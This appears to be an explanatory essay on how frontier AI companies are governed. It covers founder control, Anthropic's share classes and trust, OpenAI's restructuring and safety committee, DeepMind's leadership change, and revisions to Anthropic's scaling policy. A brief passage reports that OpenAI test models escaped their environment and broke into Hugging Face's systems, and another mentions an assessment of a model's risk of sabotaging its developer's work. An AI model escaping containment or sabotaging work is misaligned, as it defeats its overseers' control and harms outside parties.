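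One could still describe the reversal as a decision about safety. The executives argued that destroying OpenAI would defeat its mission, and mass resignations would have moved most of its researchers to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit board had no authority over them. Toner seems to have thought that destroying the company could be better than keeping it going on the wrong terms. They had a weekend to settle this important disagreement, and there is no record of anyone comparing the risks of the two outcomes before the board gave way.

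## Who can replace the head of an AI company?

Researchers have studied the removal of chief executives for decades, mostly at companies with more ordinary boards and products than OpenAI's. Their findings still suggest what might happen to a founder whom staff and investors consider indispensable.

A start-up's success can put its founder's job at risk. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) studied 202 internet start-ups and found that a founder's chance of being replaced as CEO rose dramatically after the company finished its product and after it raised money from outside investors. Companies celebrate both events, as Wasserman points out in *When Founders Are Replaced* (STVP, 2024), a recorded talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship program.

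Once a product is finished, a company needs someone who can sell it, and new investors often want a say in who runs the company. According to *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, companies backed by venture capital appear to replace their founders markedly more often than companies without powerful outside investors. Altman lost his job less than a year after ChatGPT's launch and in the same year as a new agreement with Microsoft, so the timing fits Wasserman's pattern. But the usual mechanism, pressure from investors, doesn't fit, because OpenAI's largest investor helped bring him back.

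Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) looked at several industries and found that founders were more likely to remain head of the company when the top management team had more specialized technical knowledge. That should make the founders of AI companies less likely to be replaced than those of most internet start-ups.

Warren Boeker's study of semiconductor companies, *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992), found that powerful chief executives tended to keep their jobs when the company performed poorly, while managers below them were dismissed instead. If an AI company fell behind, it would probably replace other executives rather than an indispensable founder.

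William Ocasio's *Political Dynamics and the Circulation of Power* (1994) studied large US industrial corporations between 1960 and 1990. Its evidence mostly supported the idea that a leader's power fades over time, especially when business is bad. The leader's ideas can go out of date, and ambitious colleagues can organize against the leader. The competing idea is that power becomes entrenched, because leaders who stay long enough can fill the board with allies, until hardly anyone imagines the company without them.

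In *Power dynamics within top management*, Shen and Cannella (2002) examined 387 large US corporations and concluded that other senior executives often play an important role in dismissing the chief executive. However, they studied dismissals after which an insider took over, so their findings may exaggerate the role of insiders in general.

Being indispensable to staff and investors therefore does little to protect a founder from close colleagues. Sutskever and Murati supplied much of the case against Altman, and Murati briefly replaced him. His support among staff and investors mattered only after the vote, when it made the dismissal impossible to sustain. Studies of why leaders leave offer little evidence about such reversals, since very few dismissed chief executives return within a week.

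### Anthropic

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock, three of which exist only to give people votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
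| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A holding company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides who fills the other three seats (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The four serving in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows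 ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A fifth trustee seat was empty.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would need directors willing to dismiss him as chief executive, and they could replace any of the four directors they choose who refused. If the other three directors supported him, all four would have to vote to dismiss him. Even then, he might stay on the board, because the founders could keep electing him.

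An empty board seat would make it harder to dismiss the chief executive. In early October, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break ties. If the board had split three to three, Amodei might have had the deciding vote on his own dismissal. The Trust could prevent this by filling the seat.

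The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. They had divided their stake fairly evenly, which would have left each of them with limited influence once the public could buy shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10% of Anthropic. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% without reducing their 50.1% of the votes.

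The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the votes of the Class F share follow the split among Class A shareholders. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If only three remained, any two of them could decide how to cast a majority of the general votes.

The Trust's power doesn't expire, but others may be able to change it. Before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the Trust, and the Trust had to consent to any conversion of its special share into ordinary stock. But the agreement governing the Trust isn't public, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors had what it called a "kill switch".

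Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust under the new structure. Employees could therefore use their votes to block or help founders who wanted to weaken the Trust. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would be very difficult because several groups would have to agree. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

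### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, although it owns only 26% of the business. An October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirmed this power. The Foundation could therefore replace the company's board for refusing to dismiss Altman or for trying to dismiss him.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would often be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

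Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the safety researchers whom the directors had considered adding before they dismissed Altman, joined that board in September 2026. He attends the commercial board's meetings as an observer, so he can't vote on its decisions about the chief executive.

Several executives who might have succeeded Altman, or argued with him, left in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, they included Fidji Simo, his top deputy; Brad Lightcap, the longtime chief operating officer; and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. Simo had been on health leave and stayed on as an adviser. Dresser had been in the job for less than a year, and OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic from Wiz, a cybersecurity company owned by Google. The heads of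 ethics and safety also left.

Greg Brockman's role grew at the same time. He had focused on computing power and models the year before, but by July he was paying more attention to how OpenAI sells its technology. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Brockman was meeting more customers and teams than ever and hoped to build a leadership team that would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

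Another of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This resembles Boeker's finding, since the company was trying to catch a rival and the people at the top stayed. But anonymous sources close to the winners have reason to call those who left weak performers. Simo's health is another possible explanation for at least one departure, and Brockman publicly attributed the changes to a new corporate focus.

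There is no public evidence that the departures changed a safety policy. In November, Stokel-Walker described the same release procedure, in which the CEO has the final say. New managers may apply the procedure differently. Axios cites a *Wired* report of a messy reorganization of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models, but neither outlet connects the reorganization to a change in what OpenAI will release.

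The departures may still have made Altman harder to replace. A board that wants to remove a chief executive quickly needs someone inside the company who can take over, as Murati did for a few days. Brockman is now among the most prominent insiders, and he quit in protest when the board removed Altman in 2023.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so its head reports to a more senior executive. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced on August 5, 2026, that Demis Hassabis would stop running the laboratory he had co-founded. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and was still in charge in November. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, he reports directly to Pichai and oversees frontier research, the development of Gemini and the Gemini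 app.

Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026) reports that he said AGI was "close at hand" and that giving up daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) gives a less flattering background of delayed models and several high-profile departures. Both accounts may be true. A senior title also lets a company replace a founder as CEO without losing him, and Wasserman noted that many founders stay after someone else takes over.

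Nobody has reported a revolt like the one at OpenAI. Hassabis stayed and publicly supported the change, so employees had little reason to rebel. Staff who objected would also have faced a much larger corporation that didn't depend on any one laboratory's investors.

The change in leadership could matter for safety, because Kavukcuoglu is responsible for both the research and the product. But outsiders can't tell whether it changed who approves a risky release, because Google DeepMind's safety framework doesn't name the body that does.

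### Does founder control protect a mission?

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Without that share, shareholders might punish the company for delaying a profitable model or spending heavily on safety research. Seven founders are also less likely than one to act on a whim.

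But the Trust already prevented shareholders from taking over the board, because it elects the majority of directors. The founders' share adds protection in other votes and could block attempts by investors to weaken the Trust. It also protects the founders from the Trust by giving them three board seats and a part in any attempt to overrule the Trust.

Special shares for founders are common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors evidently don't suffer much on average, although the higher returns may arise because the most promising companies are the ones that can demand such terms. Shareholder returns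 are also weak evidence of whether founders are careful with a dangerous product.

Losing the shareholders' check may not matter much for safety, because investors are more likely to remove a founder for moving too slowly than for taking risks with other people's lives. The Trust's independence is more important, because the Trust is the body that might remove a reckless founder. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four serving in October came from AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

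Trustees can also make mistakes, which is an argument for letting someone overrule them. A paper discussed by Fortune argued that Anthropic's earlier arrangement was better than OpenAI's, partly because investors could end it. Giving that power to founders and employees makes sense if they care more about the mission than investors do. It works badly if the trustees want to remove a founder whom the staff admire. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back, whereas Anthropic's employees might be able to help their founders by voting.

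## How do AI companies founded on a mission change their structure?

A founder, a trust or a nonprofit board can protect a company's mission only while the company keeps the structure that gives them power. OpenAI has replaced its structure twice. Researchers call an organization's gradual move away from its founding purpose "mission drift". In a classic example, the drift began when an organization tried to win local support.

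The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and develop a poor region. The agency had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies. It ran its farm programs through the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to a lobby of better-off farmers. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, describes how the colleges and their allies helped protect the agency but also gained influence inside it. The agency came to oppose another federal program that served poorer farmers, and it retreated from a policy of keeping the land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

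Selznick used the term co-optation for when an organization absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to remove a threat, and the outsiders then change its goals. Co-optation can be formal, when outsiders receive visible positions but little power, or informal, when they gain real power that nobody publicly acknowledges. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the same history, puts more weight on open conflict and "ruthless domination". On that view, an organization's purpose changes because one side wins a conflict, and the change can be sudden.

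People also disagree about when a change counts as drift. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines drift as a mismatch that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they believe it stands for. The same change can make an organization look inauthentic to some people and responsive to others. For example, when Disney released a more adult film under its family brand, industry experts saw a sensible response to a changing market.

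Grimes and colleagues expect organizations that depend on powerful funders to change the core of their business, such as whom they serve. They also expect this of organizations with plenty of spare resources, whose leaders have room to experiment. That makes the theory hard to test on OpenAI, which has been both short of money for its plans and extremely well funded. Their definition is also awkward for studying safety, because a company that weakened a safeguard without any outsider noticing would not count as having drifted. When a company changes its structure, it is more useful to ask who could stop a dangerous project before the change and who can stop one afterward.

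### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because they wanted research "free from financial obligations" (OpenAI, 2015). They warned that human-level AI could do great damage if built or used incorrectly, and they wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. This safety argument rested on incentives rather than on any technical finding. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI later reported that the nonprofit had raised $137 million in cash.

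In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed adding a for-profit business and fell out over who would control it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Sam Altman testified that Elon Musk pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted control to pass to his children when he died. Altman said the founders wanted to prevent any one person from controlling AGI, however good that person's intentions. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that both men wanted to be chief executive, so Altman's principle also served his ambition. Musk told the court he was the one defending the original mission.

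The danger of one person controlling AGI is a serious safety argument, but Musk and Altman could each use it against the other. If Altman's account is right, this concern kept Musk from running the company, while the founders largely agreed that they needed a business. Musk, who had given $38 million, left the board in February 2018. Altman testified that Musk's failure to keep his promises put OpenAI in a very difficult position.

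The for-profit company followed in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff. Employees and investors could now own stakes with capped returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. They invested a little over $100 million, so they could have collected about $10 billion before the nonprofit received any excess from their stakes.

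OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 because it needed capital, and it set many of its limits on investors for safety reasons. The nonprofit's board kept control of the business. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did couldn't vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI also said it would merge with an organization that shared its values, at investors' expense if necessary, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety.

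Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license what it made but did not have to. In March 2019, OpenAI had planned to concentrate on technology and leave commercial products for later. But by 2020, according to OpenAI (2024), it had to show that its technology could earn revenue in order to raise more money, so it built its first product.

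This part of OpenAI's history most resembles Selznick's case. The company's need for investors' money had changed what it did, even though investors hadn't taken over the board. By its own account, OpenAI built the product to raise capital. It adds that it also learned from the product how different safety in the real world is from safety in a laboratory, which may well be true.

OpenAI also reworded its mission. In 2019 it replaced the 2015 phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" with the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company maintains that the new wording served the same goal. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) was less confident and asked what would prevent further changes and whether the 100-fold cap might one day become 1,000-fold.

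### The attempt to end nonprofit control

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The new corporation would "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would receive shares and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

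OpenAI's reason was again the need for capital. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but its rivals were now investing hundreds of billions. Investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares and a simpler structure. OpenAI also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction the 2019 structure had been designed to impose. OpenAI did not argue in the announcement that ending nonprofit control would make its models safer.

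Safety arguments came mostly from the plan's opponents. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, feared that a rich nonprofit doing charity elsewhere would leave the corporation free to become a normal company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They argued that the plan would remove the public's safeguards on how OpenAI developed AGI (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 2025). OpenAI replied that some of its critics now worked at Anthropic, and the group answered that none of the former employees who signed the letter did.

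The attorneys general had unusual authority because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI had named all of humanity as its beneficiary. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive the full $40 billion from a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

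On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Both sides had reasons to say so, since OpenAI still needed the officials' consent and the officials could take credit. But OpenAI gave up something it had publicly said it wanted, so outside pressure is the most convincing explanation. The open letter probably mattered less than the officials' review, because it appeared only twelve days before the announcement, when the officials had already been talking to the company for months.

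OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is a weak argument, because if competition keeps profits modest, investors never reach the cap and lose nothing. The cap matters only if profits become enormous, which is the case OpenAI created it for. A better argument is that a complicated structure deters investors even when it is unlikely to cost them anything.

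### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The OpenAI Foundation then held 26% of the business, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The critics behind the April letter compared this result with the earlier structures in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

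| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the management of the business | None | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
| Directors' duty | Mission ahead of profit | Balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, based on press reports | 26%, plus possible extra shares |

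The conditions on safety are the most specific. The corporation's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security matters. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit, and the committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. The committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) goes further and requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety. By September 2026, OpenAI had not written the power to halt releases into its Preparedness Framework, which still described the committee's role in weaker terms.

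Other conditions protect the structure itself. The corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create new shares that can elect directors. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a new mission, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. Executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the corporation must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

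California can use the 21 days to object or go to court, but the agreement doesn't give it an automatic veto. The Foundation keeps its special powers only while it holds a particular class of stock, and its board, which largely overlaps with the corporation's, can give up that stock.

Shareholders also gained the power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the company. With those stakes and one vote per share, holders of about nine-tenths of that 74% would have to vote together to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. They would need Microsoft's votes, since the other shareholders held only 47%.

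Microsoft's earlier rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to sell AGI. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reports that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, through 2032. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

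The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but its reversal supports Weissman. Some better evidence of control came in 2026, when Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance.

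The committee's oversight faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether the committee had known of earlier failures. The group also found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the corporation. Few outsiders can check whether the committee uses its approval right well, because OpenAI hasn't published what it counts as a safety or security decision.

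The group also complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do within a year. Paul Christiano's appointment in September appears to meet Delaware's version of this condition. California's version refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, so read literally, it may require someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025.

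### Did OpenAI need to give up so much?

OpenAI's claim that it needed more capital is hard to dispute, since a laboratory funded by $137 million in donations could not have trained the models that OpenAI trains now. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, and in May 2025 he wrote that serving everyone might eventually cost trillions of dollars. People who think a careful company must be at the frontier to influence how others build AI have good reason to accept investors.

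But OpenAI's need for investors' money doesn't settle how much control they should get in return, so someone could accept that need and still reject the December 2024 plan. SoftBank had made $22.5 billion conditional on a completed restructuring, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), it reportedly approved the money a few days before OpenAI announced that the restructuring was complete. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. They were evidently willing to fund a company while a nonprofit appointed its directors, so OpenAI probably didn't need to end nonprofit control to raise capital on this scale.

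The same evidence is much less informative about the profit cap, because OpenAI removed the cap before the money arrived. Investors might have refused to pay so much for capped shares. They may also have given little weight to the nonprofit's control because they expected it to be weak, in which case their willingness to pay doesn't show that strong control is compatible with large investments.

Not For Private Gain makes the more basic objection that the business existed to finance the nonprofit's governance of AGI, and that OpenAI has made the business an end in itself. The group still judged the final deal a substantial improvement on the December plan. It also saw a new danger in promising the Foundation extra shares for tenfold growth, which could make the Foundation's directors favor speed when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

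### What the courts left undecided

Musk's lawsuit put some of these choices before a jury. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk had given his money without conditions, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Brockman revealed that his stake was worth about $30 billion. This shows how much an OpenAI leader could gain from the change to a for-profit company, but not whether Brockman would have chosen differently without the stake.

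The trial revealed little about whether the structure made AI safer. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years, and Musk had filed the case in 2024. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Musk said he would appeal.

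Time limits on lawsuits work better for a single broken promise than for a gradual change. The first small step may cause little harm that a plaintiff can show, and the deadline may have passed by the time the change is obvious. The attorneys general avoided this problem by reviewing the restructuring before OpenAI carried it out.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

DeepMind's founders made a similar argument about control but had much less success. After selling the company to Google in 2014, they negotiated for years for a separate legal structure. Among other ideas, they considered the kind of structure nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

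Their argument closely resembles the one Altman says he used against Musk. Nothing suggests that Google refuted it, but Google owned DeepMind and supplied its money and computing power. DeepMind had no nonprofit above it, so no attorney general had a duty to protect its beneficiaries. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products.

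DeepMind's founders might have obtained better terms in 2014, when Google wanted to buy the company and they could still refuse to sell. OpenAI's critics had similar leverage in 2025, because the company could not complete its restructuring without the consent of officials who were willing to listen to them.

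## Why do companies rewrite their own safety rules?

A company can rewrite its voluntary safety rules without outside consent, whereas OpenAI needed the consent of two attorneys general to finish changing its structure. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust has no veto.

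Companies usually say they revise their rules because they have learned more about the risks. Critics suspect that they drop a rule when it is about to restrict them. The date of a revision doesn't show which explanation is right, because companies also tend to discover that a threshold is badly drawn when one of their models gets close to it. Better evidence comes from which restrictive rules a company kept and what it put in place of the ones it dropped.

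### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which were stricter for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the original text as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

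Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote. Many people thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

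Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Don't train or deploy | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, subject to the exception | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of models by hostile states | Protection required at a later level | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
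| AI that does AI research | Show that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold, and a similar argument is only recommended |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Overall risk reports | None required | Every three to six months, including some internal models |

Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

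Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely case. Amodei describes US frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so at similar cost. Its safety target can therefore rise as its rivals improve, much like the aspiration levels that Cyert and March described, but the company doesn't have to delay a model to reach the target.

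### The argument about pausing alone

Anthropic argues mainly that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded in Version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen.

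In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks a leading company can make others safer. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

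Anthropic also gives two practical reasons. The first is that its tests haven't settled how high the risk is. In 2023 the company hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The second reason is that one company can't provide some safeguards by itself. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

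Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold. Admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The main argument's weakness is that every company can use it. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulators. If every company acts on this belief, none slows down, even if each would prefer that they all did. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. They doubt that others would react the same way if a company admitted to unacceptable risk in a published report.

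A pause by one company lowers the total risk if

D + S > L

where D is the danger it avoids from its own models, S is the reduction in risk if others follow its example, and L is the extra risk that arises because it has fallen behind. Anthropic's argument assumes that L is large and S is small. But L depends on the length of the pause. After a few weeks a company still has its researchers, its customers and a nearly current model, and after a year it may not. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause, which the old policy could have required, than against a short one.

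### What the old rules were about to require

Anthropic did comply with one demanding rule. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models without being sure they had crossed the threshold. To meet the standard, it built better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons.

Earlier the same month, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that the weapons risk depends on large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get it through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. This is plausible, but the exclusion also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it.

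The next threshold was for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold in Version 3.0. It had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, but the change meant it would not have to show in the future that it had reduced such risks to an acceptable level.

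Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, led the rewrite. He says he had been pushing for it for about a year, so neither the February evaluation nor Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that month can have been the original cause. But he also says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the later thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected safeguards by then without slowing down, perhaps for years. So the critics are right that Anthropic changed the rule partly because it was going to have to follow it.

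In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how much weight one gives to the exception in the footnote, which Anthropic never had to invoke because it rewrote the policy first.

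Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an openly weaker policy to either pausing and falling behind or keeping the commitment and using the exception. They hadn't expected Anthropic to pause anyway. They still worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding enough in return.

Anthropic says it now wants commitments that are "difficult but still achievable". So the binding part of its policy describes what the company thinks it can manage alone, while its recommendations for the industry describe what it thinks would be safe. Anthropic also found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It has largely stopped doing so and instead reports on existing models every few months, which fits what Cyert and March called uncertainty avoidance.

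### Changes in both directions

Other revisions to Anthropic's policy made some rules stricter and others looser, often in the same document.

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full evaluations every six months instead of three |
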